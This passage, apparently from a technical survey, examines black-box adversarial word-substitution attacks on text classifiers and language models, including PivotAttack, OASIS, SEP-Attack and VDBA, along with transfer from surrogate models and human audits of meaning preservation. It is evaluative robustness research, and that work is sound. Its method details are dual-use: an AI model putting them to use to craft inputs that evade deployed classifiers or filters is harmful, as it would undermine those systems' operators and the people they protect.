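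4. **Continue with other words.** If queries remain, it moves on to words outside the pivot set, in the order of their estimates from step 2.

In one MR example, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the best single word was "great", but its retention precision was below the threshold. Adding "character" raised the precision enough to meet the threshold, so the pivot set was "great" and "character".

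Step 2 has to compare many candidate sets with few queries. Liang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set is an arm, and each pull is one query with a random variant that keeps the set. Some attacks on graphs also use bandits.

The pulls follow KL-LUCB, from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). It calculates an upper and a lower confidence bound for each arm and keeps sampling the two arms whose order is most in doubt: the leading arm with the lowest lower bound and the challenger with the highest upper bound. It stops when the challenger's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound.

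### Working out the confidence bound

Suppose a share p of N variants keeps the label. In step 1, the lower bound on the true retention precision is the smallest q for which

d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ log(1/δ)/N

The distance d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate of q would explain an observed rate of p. The number δ is the accepted risk of error. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) defines δ for bandits by requiring the method to choose the right arms with probability at least 1 − δ.

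If all the variants keep the label, p = 1 and d is −log q, so the bound is δ^(1/N). With 20 variants and δ = 0.05, this is exp(−3.0/20), or about 0.86. A text with a true retention precision of 0.86 would produce 20 unchanged labels in a row 5% of the time.

Bandit sampling uses the same formula but replaces log(1/δ) with a larger term to account for the number of arms and repeated checks. The table shows the simpler bound for step 1.

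| Variants | Labels unchanged | δ | Confidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 15% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.85 | 15% | 0.69 |

The last two rows use PivotAttack's published settings, N = 5 and δ = 0.85. If all five variants keep the label, the bound is 0.97, but with only 15% confidence. For any cutoff between 0.69 and 0.97, step 1 therefore gives up on a text exactly when all five variants keep the label. It would still give up 17% of the time on a text whose label flips in 30% of variants, since 0.7⁵ = 0.17.

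The published ε is 0.9, so the bandit guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 15%, the chosen set's retention precision is no more than 0.9 below the best available. Retention precision can't exceed 1, so nearly any set qualifies. The stopping rule is equally loose, because the gap can exceed 0.9 only if the lower bound is below 0.1. With these settings the method is a heuristic, although Liang and colleagues describe it as rigorous. They may have chosen these settings because stricter ones would use too many queries.

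Even the first round of step 2 seems to exceed the query quota. On an average MR text, five variants for each of 18 one-word sets would take 90 queries, and the quota is 80. On an average Yelp text, the same round would take 665. The code probably counts each reply towards every set whose words the variant kept, which would require far fewer queries but make the estimates correlated.

### Results with 100 queries

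The table compares PivotAttack with the best of seven other label-only attacks in Liang and colleagues' tests. HyGloadAttack, from 2024, has a random start and then combines a gradient-like search over word vectors with word exchanges. The Amazon dataset contains product reviews averaging 79 words.

| Dataset | BERT, PivotAttack | BERT, best other | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, PivotAttack | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, best other |
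|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 47.5% | 41.3% (HyGloadAttack) | 32.1% | 30.0% (LimeAttack) |
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 27.2% (LimeAttack) | 29.6% | 26.8% (genetic) |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 39.0% (VIWHard) | 46.2% | 45.8% (HyGloadAttack) |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 16.3% (HyGloadAttack) | 6.5% | 6.3% (LeapAttack) |
| Yelp | 9.7% | 9.7% (HyGloadAttack) | 3.9% | 3.7% (LimeAttack, TextHacker) |

PivotAttack clearly leads on the short texts, but the differences on the longer ones are small. On Yelp with Qwen2.5, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, or about two texts in a thousand. With BERT, an attack that starts from a heavily changed text matched PivotAttack on Yelp and beat it on Amazon, though it changed more words.

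Liang and colleagues attribute part of PivotAttack's lead to capturing the combined effect of several edits, especially in long texts. The perturbation rates give little support for this. Against BERT, PivotAttack changed 5.9% of the words on MR and 1.0% on Yelp, which is about one word in a text of average length on either dataset. The rate on Yahoo supports the explanation better, at 1.9%, or about three words.

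The limit on changed words also differs from a fixed ρ. PivotAttack's limit is

h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm/L)

where B_rm is the number of queries left and L is the length of the text. With 20 queries left and 20 words, the second term is 1, so the cap h_max alone decides how many words may change. The published settings include a base of 0.1 but no value for the cap. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 0.1 and attacked WordLSTM, success on MR fell from 50.6% to 47.2%, below LimeAttack's 48.3%. On Yelp it fell from 16.8% to 14.4%, still above LimeAttack's 11.9% but level with TextHacker's 14.5%.

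Success rates from the two papers can't be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues report 29.2% for LimeAttack against BERT on MR, while Liang and colleagues report 40.1% with the same budget. The four older attacks that both papers tested also had success rates 10 to 12 points higher against BERT in the later paper, but the two papers' results for WordLSTM and WordCNN were much closer to each other. So the later paper's copy of BERT was probably easier to attack.

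### Do pivot words flip the label?

Replacing a word whose presence keeps the label doesn't necessarily change the label, although PivotAttack assumes it does. For example, a classifier might label a review positive if it contains at least one of the words "charming", "funny" and "moving". In a review that contains all three, keeping "charming" guarantees a positive label, so its retention precision is 1, but replacing it alone never flips the label because the other two words remain.

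Another classifier might require both "hardly" and "dull" to assign the original label. If each variant masks half of the words, variants that keep "hardly" preserve the label only half of the time, while variants that keep both words always preserve it. Replacing either word flips the label, so the pivot set identifies the right targets, but only after a second round.

The method therefore works when the label depends on a few words together and fails when several words could each support it alone. Step 1 should remove many texts of the second kind, since their labels survive most random masking. Masking also removes a word's meaning entirely, whereas a close synonym may keep whatever the classifier was relying on.

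The idea of measuring which words are sufficient for a prediction comes from Anchors, a 2018 method for explaining classifiers, and may be better suited to explaining classifiers than to attacking them. Ten computer science students generally found the words PivotAttack chose more reasonable than those LimeAttack chose. For a review beginning "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack chose "even" and "it". The students' judgments show that the words make sense as explanations, but not that changing them flips the label.

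A more direct test replaced the pivot set with random words. Against WordLSTM with 100 queries, success fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Choosing the pivot words helps, but random words still achieved 91% of PivotAttack's original success rate on MR and 82% on Yelp. The random version also beat LimeAttack on Yelp, and on MR it beat four of the five attacks with a random start. Most of PivotAttack's performance seems to come from making a few changes to the original text, with some help from the flexible limit.

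### Less success with more queries

In a second ablation, with 300 queries, the full attack did slightly worse than it had with 100. This contradicts Liang and colleagues' finding that success rises with the budget. They don't comment on the drop or say which classifier they attacked. The table compares the ablation with their results for 100 queries.

| Test | Success, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp | Success, MR | Words changed, MR |
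|---|---|---|---|---|
| ablation, 300 queries | 15.2% | 1.2% | 49.8% | 5.0% |
| WordLSTM, 100 queries | 16.8% | 1.4% | 50.6% | 5.1% |
| WordLSTM, 100 queries, limit fixed at 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% | 47.2% | 4.8% |
| BERT, 100 queries | 9.7% | 1.0% | 47.5% | 5.9% |

If the ablation used BERT, or WordLSTM with the fixed limit, success rose with the budget on both datasets. The fixed limit better matches the share of words changed on MR. A real decline is also possible, because the search for pivot words may take up to 240 of the 300 queries, and more sampling could lead it to choose sufficient words that don't flip the label. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

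In the same ablation, success fell to 13.8% on Yelp and 47.9% on MR without step 1, which discards some texts. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to wasted queries. But each text has its own budget, so giving up on one saves no queries for the others and can only turn a possible success into a failure. The drop would make sense if the code excluded discarded texts from the success rate, or skipped the pivot search for them and went straight to substitution.

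### What changes with 1,000 queries

The ranking of the two approaches can reverse when the query budget grows. The next table shows success rates against DistilBERT on Yelp. The figures for 100 queries come from Liang and colleagues, and those for 1,000 queries come from Chen and colleagues, who also required a similarity of at least 0.9.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 8.0% | 19.0% |
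| VIWHard | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| TextHacker | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| LeapAttack | 7.6% | 52.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 7.0% | 63.8% |

With 100 queries, all five attacks are within 1.3 percentage points of one another. With 1,000, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack have enough queries to repair their heavily changed texts and far outperform the two attacks that choose important words first. HQA-Attack reaches 73.9% with 1,000 queries.

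This pattern has exceptions. Against a Qwen2.5 model without fine-tuning, LimeAttack succeeded on 38.3% to 53.6% of texts with 1,000 queries, depending on the dataset, while HQA-Attack succeeded on only 16.1% to 19.3%. On short texts, LimeAttack also remained competitive at larger budgets in its own paper's tests. Starting from the original text makes sense with 100 queries, but the repair methods are usually the better first choice for long texts with 1,000 queries.

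### OASIS: three attacks with one budget

Two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different texts. OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, therefore runs three attacks in sequence. Each starts from the original text and can use whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The sequence stops when an attack produces a text that flips the label and meets the limits on similarity and changed words.

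In one SST-2 example, HQA-Attack changed two words, producing "harmoniously speaking we 're in all of me realm again", which failed the quality limits. VIWHard changed only the first word, to "smoothly", and its text passed.

Chen and colleagues used BERT and 100 MR texts to choose the sequence HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker, then applied the same sequence to other classifiers and datasets. For comparison, they combined HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, the three attacks that had done best individually on the same texts. Those three succeeded on many of the same texts, which makes sense because they all use a random start. VIWHard is weaker alone, but it works differently and can succeed on texts that the others miss.

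Against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, OASIS succeeded on 56.5% of texts and the three strongest attacks on 49.5%. The difference was smaller on SST-2, at 42.0% versus 40.1%.

The Yahoo comparison looks less impressive beside the 55.8% for HQA-Attack alone. OASIS improved on this by 0.7 percentage points, or about four or five texts if the model labels 64% of Yahoo texts correctly, as in the tests of Liang and colleagues. OASIS also changed more of the words, 4.4% compared with 2.4%.

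The 49.5% is hard to explain. That sequence begins with HQA-Attack, which should receive the full 1,000 queries, so the sequence should succeed at least as often as HQA-Attack alone, apart from random variation. The runs may have used different settings, or the code may limit each attack's share of the budget.

Across all 20 combinations of classifier and dataset, OASIS beat the best single attack by a median of about 3.3 points. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for WordLSTM on AG News to 15.8 for WordCNN on SST-2. This is better evidence for combining attacks than the Yahoo result, especially since the best single attack varies and a tester wouldn't know in advance which one it is.

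### Is the evolutionary search necessary?

OASIS finds its sequence with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for sequences with high success and few changed words. NSGA-II keeps those that no other sequence beats on both measures, and a second method, TOPSIS, then picks the best compromise among them.

With seven attacks and three positions, there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences. The evolutionary search uses a population of 30 for ten generations, so it could perform 330 evaluations, counting the initial population. Trying all 210 sequences would take fewer evaluations and be certain to include the best one. If the program saves earlier results, the search can't need more than 210 evaluations either, but it still has no clear advantage. It would be more useful with a larger pool, since choosing five attacks from 15 gives 360,360 sequences.

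Chen and colleagues compared NSGA-II with random search but not with trying every sequence of attacks. On Yahoo, random search selected VIWHard, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack and succeeded on only 28.1% of texts. On SST-2, it did almost as well as NSGA-II, with 41.2% compared with 42.0%.

Another ablation suggests that the order of the attacks matters far more than the search algorithm. When the search optimised for success alone, it selected VIWHard, then HQA-Attack, then TextHoaxer. This sequence, the reduced version of OASIS mentioned earlier, had a success rate of 27.3% on Yahoo, about half that of HQA-Attack alone. VIWHard probably used most of the query budget before HQA-Attack could start. The problem would have been hard to see during the search, which used MR texts, because they are much shorter than Yahoo texts.

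The search sample is also small. With 100 texts and a success rate near 40%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the sequence that scored highest among the 210 may have done so by chance. A larger sample that includes long texts would probably help more than a better algorithm.

A tester could also compare sequences with far fewer queries by running the seven attacks separately and recording when each finds a valid text and when it stops. This works because every attack starts again from the original text. For 100 texts, it takes at most 700,000 queries, compared with up to 21 million for running all 210 sequences. The tester can then estimate the result of any order from the records, and needs new queries only to check the most promising orders, because attacks with random steps or budget-dependent rules may behave differently in a sequence.

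## Preparing the attack on other models

Most of the searches described so far start from scratch on each text and use only the tested classifier's outputs. A tester can do much of this work beforehand on surrogate models, without querying the tested classifier. The tester can build complete altered texts on the surrogates and send only the best few to the tested classifier, or use the surrogates to learn which substitutions tend to flip labels and try those first. Both methods rely on transfer, the tendency of a text that misleads one model to mislead others.

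### How often altered texts transfer

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) attacked 63 classifiers and tested 500 successful texts from each on the others. The table gives their results for PWWS on AG News. Each row is the type of model they attacked, and each column is the type they tested the texts on. The BERT group includes the variants RoBERTa and ALBERT.

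| Built on | Misled LSTM | Misled CNN | Misled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer than half of the adversarial texts transferred, even between models of the same type. BERT models were hard to mislead with texts made for other types of model, possibly because BERT models spread their attention over more words.

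Yuan and colleagues also measured which differences between models reduce transfer most. Their baseline was transfer between two copies of the same model with different random starting values. Changing the tokenisation, the way a model splits text into words, word pieces or characters, had the largest effect, lowering transfer by an average of 28.6 percentage points. Changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, the word vectors by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. With a genetic search in place of PWWS, the order was the same but every drop was under five points.

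Sending several texts improves the odds that at least one will transfer. If ten texts each had an independent 20% chance of transferring, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. But texts built on the same surrogate tend to exploit the same weaknesses, so the tester needs varied ones.

### SEP-Attack

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, get this variety by weighting four surrogates in different ways. To attack BERT, they use ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. For a weighting w, the attack tries to minimise

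δ(x′) = Σ wₙ [Mₙ(x′, y) − max Mₙ(x′, z)]

where Mₙ(x′, y) is the probability surrogate n gives the correct label y, and the maximum runs over the wrong labels z. A negative δ means that the weighted surrogates favour a wrong label.

The attack draws many random weightings and picks four with a determinantal point process, a method for choosing varied subsets. This method is more likely to pick sets with a large determinant of WWᵀ, where each row of W is one weighting. With two surrogates, the weightings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give a determinant of 0.64, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give 0.01.

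For each weighting, the attack repeats three steps ten times. The numbers below are for an AG News text of 43 words.

1. **Order the words.** It deletes each word in turn, measures δ, and draws a random order that favours influential words.
2. **Overshoot.** It replaces words in that order, each with the synonym that lowers δ most, until at least 20% have changed. That takes nine words.
3. **Trim.** It restores the words whose loss hurts the attack least until the text meets the real limit of 15%, which leaves six changed words.

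Overshooting lets the attack correct a poor ranking by dropping words that turned out to contribute little. In step 1, the formula meant to spread out the importance scores probably has the wrong sign in its exponent. It multiplies the scores by 10 to the power ⌈log₁₀(range)⌉, which shrinks a range of 0.05 to 0.005.

Four weightings and ten rounds produce 40 candidates. To choose ten, the attack swaps a few of each candidate's changed words for other close synonyms and averages δ over these neighbours. A candidate whose neighbours also mislead the surrogates should depend less on the surrogates' peculiarities. The attack then sends the ten best candidates to the tested classifier and succeeds if at least one flips the label.

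The table compares the results against BERT with those of the best of six attacks that were allowed 100 queries per text. The Bayesian attack is by Lee and colleagues.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best other attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 63.1% (LeapAttack) |
| AG News | 58.8% | 40.5% (Bayesian) |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% (TextBugger) |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% (Bayesian) |

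The MR result deserves less weight than the others. Liu and colleagues report that their BERT labels 96.7% of MR texts correctly, compared with 86.0% in the tests of Jin and colleagues, so some test texts may have been in the training data. The choice of surrogates also helped, because ALBERT and RoBERTa are closely related to BERT. A tester with only an LSTM and a CNN would probably do worse.

Overshooting contributed far more than the choice of candidates. On AG News, lowering the overshoot limit from 20% to 17.5% reduced success from 58.8% to 50.2%, while ignoring the neighbours reduced it only to 58.4%, or about two texts. One reason may be that the neighbourhood of an average AG News text contains a single neighbour. Random weightings gave 57.3%. (The ablation table lists 99.1% for the full method on Yelp, which is probably the IMDB figure copied by mistake.)

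SEP-Attack succeeded less often against large language models on both datasets. On AG News, it succeeded on 38.7% of texts with Llama 3 8B, 41.6% with Mistral 7B and 32.3% with GPT-3.5. On Yelp, the rates were 65.0%, 72.9% and 64.4%. All three models are more than two years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack had a 75.3% success rate against Google's sentiment service, twice that of the next best attack. Against Alibaba's service, its rate was 64.1%, compared with 59.8% for LeapAttack, a difference of about four reviews.

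### Learning which substitutions work

The tester can also prepare a list of substitutions instead of complete texts. Yuan and colleagues tried every synonym of every word in a set of training texts on six surrogates and averaged each substitution's effect separately for each label. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" was one of the most effective substitutions in positive film reviews. Applying the best substitutions until 30% of the words had changed misled BERT on 33.0% of AG News texts without any queries, while PWWS reached 33.2% with 178 queries per text. On MR, however, the substitutions succeeded on only 58.3% of texts, compared with 78.5% for PWWS.

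Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, learn from attacks instead of trying every synonym. They run PWWS on about 10,000 training texts and score each substitution by

A(w, w′) = [N(w, w′)/N(w)] × I(w, w′)

where N(w) counts how often w occurs, N(w, w′) counts how often PWWS replaced it with w′, and I is the average drop in the correct label's score. Suppose "charming" occurs 200 times in positive reviews. If PWWS replaced it with "cute" 60 times, for an average drop of 0.4, the score is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A replacement that it used only 10 times scores 0.045 even if the average drop was 0.9.

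The attack makes the highest-scoring substitutions one at a time and checks the label after each. If this fails, it tries random substitutions, favouring those with high scores. Finally, it restores any words it didn't need to change. On MR with BERT, the first stage alone succeeded on 85.2% of texts with an average of three queries. All three stages together succeeded on 89.3% with 25 queries and changed 11.9% of the words. PWWS succeeded on 88.9% but needed 398 queries.

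However, Yu and colleagues apparently learned these scores by running PWWS on the tested classifier itself. At 398 queries per text, that would take about 3.8 million queries before the first test. Their trial on Amazon's sentiment service is better evidence of transfer, because they learned the scores on three models of their own. The attack succeeded on 96% of the texts, but they tested only 50.

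Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, build a similar dictionary for film reviews. They take the 200 most frequent content words in IMDB, attack 100 reviews containing each one, and record the substitutions that flip the label. Each substitution's score combines its effects on the classifier's confidence and on the text's similarity to the original, its weight in a LIME-style linear model, and how often it succeeded. The attack applies up to 30 substitutions, highest scores first, and then removes the unnecessary ones.

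With a dictionary learned on the tested BERT classifier, the attack succeeded on 99.70% of texts and used 27.49 queries on average. With a dictionary learned on a similar model, it succeeded on 99.29% and used 30.01 queries. Both results came after 2,000 practice attacks on the tested classifier had adjusted the scores. Without practice, the attack with the first dictionary succeeded on 98.51% of texts and used 29.11 queries. The practice took about 58,000 queries and saved about 1.6 per text, so it would reduce the total number of queries only after about 36,000 texts.

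These query counts aren't comparable with other results on IMDB. In tests by Enhos and colleagues, TextFooler used only 107 queries per text, but ranking the words in an average IMDB review takes about 215, so they probably attacked much shorter texts. They had also trained their BERT on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to mislead.

### Surrogates without training data

All these methods need labelled texts for the same task. VDBA, the method in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), uses only the texts to be attacked. It turns each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into two clusters, and trains a surrogate with the cluster numbers as labels. It then splits each cluster again and trains further surrogates on the parts, for a total of eight. The idea is that a text pushed out of a broad group, such as positive emotions, will also lose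 its specific label, such as joy.

Five attack methods run on each of the eight surrogates, giving up to 40 candidates per text. VDBA keeps a candidate only if the surrogate's probability for the original cluster fell by at least 0.35 and the candidate's cosine similarity to the original text is at least 0.85. From these, it picks the one with the highest weighted sum of probability drop and similarity. The tester sends nothing to the tested classifier until the final measurement.

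On SST5, a set of film reviews graded from very negative to very positive, VDBA succeeded on 52.1% of texts against DistilBERT. HQA-Attack, the best of eight other attacks with at most 35 queries per text, succeeded on 46.1%. VDBA succeeded on 35.4% of SST5 texts against GPT-4o and 46.0% against Qwen2.

These rates may overstate what the surrogates contribute. With only five texts to train on, VDBA still reached 45.3% against DistilBERT, although a model can hardly learn much about sentiment from five reviews. Many successes may come from rewording alone, because the task's labels are close together. Replacing a strong adjective with a milder one can move a review from "very positive" to "positive", and the new label may be correct. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with random synonyms under the same similarity limit, which would show how much the surrogates add.

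### Similar data, labels and vocabulary

The same study shows how much transfer depends on the tested classifier's training. Wang and colleagues attacked SST5 texts with RoBERTa classifiers trained on four datasets.

| Classifier's training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SST5, film reviews | 5 | 45.0% |
| Financial PhraseBank, sentiment in financial text | 3 | 33.8% |
| TREC6, types of question | 6 | 19.4% |
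| GoEmotions, emotions | 28 | 85.7% |

The attack succeeded least often when the classifier had been trained on an unrelated task. The high success rate on GoEmotions is probably due to its 28 labels, since a small change can move a text to a neighbouring emotion. That classifier also doesn't use SST5's labels, so a success there means only that its output changed, not that a correct answer became wrong.

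A tester may not know the full list of labels. For example, a language model asked to choose from six emotions can answer "happy" when the listed label is "joy". In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) address this by querying the tested classifier on 50 texts, clustering the texts together with its answers, and training a surrogate on the clusters. They report success rates of up to 50.8% with one query per attacked text.

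Substitution lists also need a shared vocabulary. When Yu and colleagues learned their scores on IMDB and attacked BERT on MR, the success rate fell from 89.3% to 75.6%. In the other direction, it fell only from 99.9% to 98.1%, probably because a long IMDB review contains more words from the list. Architecture seems to matter less for lists than for complete texts. Enhos and colleagues learned a dictionary on BERT that fooled WordCNN on 96.8% of texts, with 35 queries and no practice attacks.

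### The limits each attack enforced

Only VDBA set a minimum sentence similarity and gave its value.

| Attack | Limit on changed words | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Yuan and colleagues | 30% | none |
| SEP-Attack | 15% | none |
| Yu and colleagues, without queries | 25% | none |
| Yu and colleagues, with queries | none | none |
| Enhos and colleagues | 30 substitutions | mentioned, no value |
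| VDBA | no value | cosine of 0.85 |

SEP-Attack's only limit is a 15% cap on the share of words changed, so it can change up to 32 words in an average IMDB review, which helps explain its 99.1% success rate there. In one example, "good performances" became "adequate performances" and "an engaging story" became "an implicate story". In another, from AG News, "organisation" became "organisms". A sentence-similarity threshold would limit the combined effect of such changes, though it would not catch every one.

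Enhos and colleagues use similarity only as one term in each substitution's score. The term is the similarity with the substitution minus the similarity without it, and they subtract it from the score. If a substitution lowers similarity from 0.97 to 0.94, the term is −0.03, and subtracting it raises the score. The published formula therefore favors substitutions that damage the meaning, contrary to its stated purpose. Even with the sign corrected, a penalty of 0.03 would be small next to terms that can approach 1.

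Testers can add a strict similarity threshold to SEP-Attack without using more queries, by discarding dissimilar candidates before choosing the final ten. The success rate would probably fall, perhaps by a lot, because none of the published steps is designed to produce high sentence similarity.

### Ten queries and four surrogates, or a hundred queries?

SEP-Attack uses more computation to make fewer queries. It takes about 21 seconds per AG News text and 245 seconds per Yelp text on the data-centre GPUs Liu and colleagues used. For 1,000 texts, that is roughly 6 hours for AG News and 68 for Yelp, and it saves 90,000 queries compared with a budget of 100 per text. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the attack saves money if a query costs more than about $0.00013 on AG News or $0.0015 on Yelp. These figures exclude training the surrogates, which adds more per text for a tester with only 50 texts.

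Preparing the attack on other models may not save time either. At the 60 queries a minute assumed earlier, using the 100-query budget takes about 28 hours, less than half the time one GPU takes to prepare the Yelp texts.

The owner of a classifier can usually query it almost for free and has little reason to use surrogates. A direct search also measures robustness more clearly, because a low transfer rate can mean either that the classifier is robust or that it differs from the surrogates. Preparing the attack on surrogates makes more sense for an outside tester who pays for each query or faces a hard limit of ten or so. It also suits someone comparing many classifiers on the same task. SEP-Attack builds its finalists without any replies from the tested classifier, so the tester can prepare ten texts once and send them to every classifier.

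## Checking that the changed texts kept their meaning

The success rates so far count texts that changed the classifier's label and passed the attack's automatic filters. In some of those texts the correct label changed too, as in the ski resort example, so the classifier's new answer was right. Someone has to read a sample of the texts to estimate how many.

Even if only a few altered texts have a new correct label, they can make up a large share of an attack's apparent successes, because a good classifier usually changes its answer when the correct answer changes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 altered texts pass the filters and 100 of them have a new correct label. If the classifier changes its answer on 80 of those 100 and on 45 of the other 900, then 80 of the 125 apparent successes, or 64%, are invalid. If a more robust classifier changes its answer on the same 80 but on only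 9 of the other 900, the invalid share rises to about 90%. Apparent successes therefore need more checking when the classifier is better.

### Why the filters let bad changes through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News texts. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. For example, "recommend" has the synonym "commend" when it means to praise and "urge" when it means to push for something. PWWS ignores these differences, so only 20.2% of its replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense.

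Counter-fitted word vectors, which TextFooler and most label-only attacks use, did no better by this measure. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.6 were other forms of the same word. The other 27 had no such link in WordNet. That count probably overstates the problem, since a word can fit a sentence without being a listed synonym, and nobody rated those words.

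The filters remove only some of these candidates. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but does not reliably show whether a synonym has the right sense. Other forms of the same word tend to score higher than true synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours changes such as "recommend" to "recommends". LanguageTool, a grammar checker, missed most errors of this kind when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, reporting only 0.97 errors per text.

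Sentence encoders have the opposite weakness, because swapping in antonyms lowers their scores about as much as swapping in synonyms. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022), the Universal Sentence Encoder scores "This movie is so good" at 0.90 against "This movie is so bad" and at 0.89 against "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad".

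### What to ask readers

The right question depends on which property the tester wants to check.

| Property | Show the original? | Question | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | no | Is this review positive or negative? | unchanged texts |
| Meaning | yes, with the changes marked | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | pairs with an obvious answer |
| Normal appearance | no | Did a person write this, or did a program alter it? | unchanged texts |

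Readers should label the altered text without seeing the original, because the original would reveal its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) made sure that nobody saw both versions of a text in the labelling part of their survey.

To judge whether a change kept the meaning, readers need to see both the original and the changed text. Morris and colleagues showed the two side by side in random order, highlighted the differences, and asked readers to rate the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They advise against asking whether two texts are similar, because readers tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

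Testers need to ask the label question about unchanged texts too, as a control. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of unchanged reviews. Without that figure, a tester would attribute all the disagreement on altered reviews to the attack.

### How many readers, and what to do when they disagree

For a fixed number of reader judgments, it is usually better to check more texts than to assign more readers to each text. If 70% of a sample of 100 texts keep their label, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and adding readers per text can't reduce it. With 400 texts, the margin is about 4.5 points.

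A few readers per text are still useful because individual readers make mistakes. If each reader gives the right label 89% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three readers is right about 97% of the time and the majority of five about 99%. The real gain is smaller because some reviews are ambiguous to everyone. Three readers per text, plus two more when they disagree, is a reasonable design for checking labels.

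Meaning is harder to agree on. Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each pair of original and changed texts on a five-point scale, and on average only 5.1 of the ten readers chose the most common answer. Averaging ratings can hide a split. Herel and colleagues had five annotators rate each pair from 1 (strongly disagree that the meanings are similar) to 4 (strongly agree), and accepted pairs with an average of at least 2.5. Ratings of 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 average 2.8, so the pair passes although three of the five annotators disagreed that the meanings were similar. A tester should therefore publish the individual ratings and report results as a range, counting unresolved texts first as valid and then as invalid.

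### Audits of the early attacks

The main audits cover attacks published between 2018 and 2021. Their numbers apply only to those attacks and settings, so later attacks need separate audits.

Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. For preserving meaning, TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. A valid example needed a rating of at least 4, which means "agree". With the strict filters described earlier, the ratings rose to about 4.

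| Dataset | Rating, original filters | Rating, strict filters | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, but some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a strict threshold also rejects good examples with low scores. The sentence threshold of 0.98 is specific to the encoder, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. When Herel and colleagues ran the strict attack with the Universal Sentence Encoder instead, it succeeded on only 0.3% of MR texts.

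In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) took 100 word replacements from each of four attacks on AG News and Yelp texts. They showed readers each replacement with its surrounding words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that it kept the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The figure was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. The last two attacks take their replacements from a masked language model.

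They then estimated how many complete texts were valid, counting a text only if every replacement in it was acceptable:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful texts with i replacements, and v is the share of replacements that readers accepted. With v = 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one replacement, 5.8% after two, and 1.4% after three. The estimated share of successful texts that were valid was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, with the other two attacks in between.

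The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But good replacements may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would contain only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, so 24% of the successes would be valid however many words had changed.

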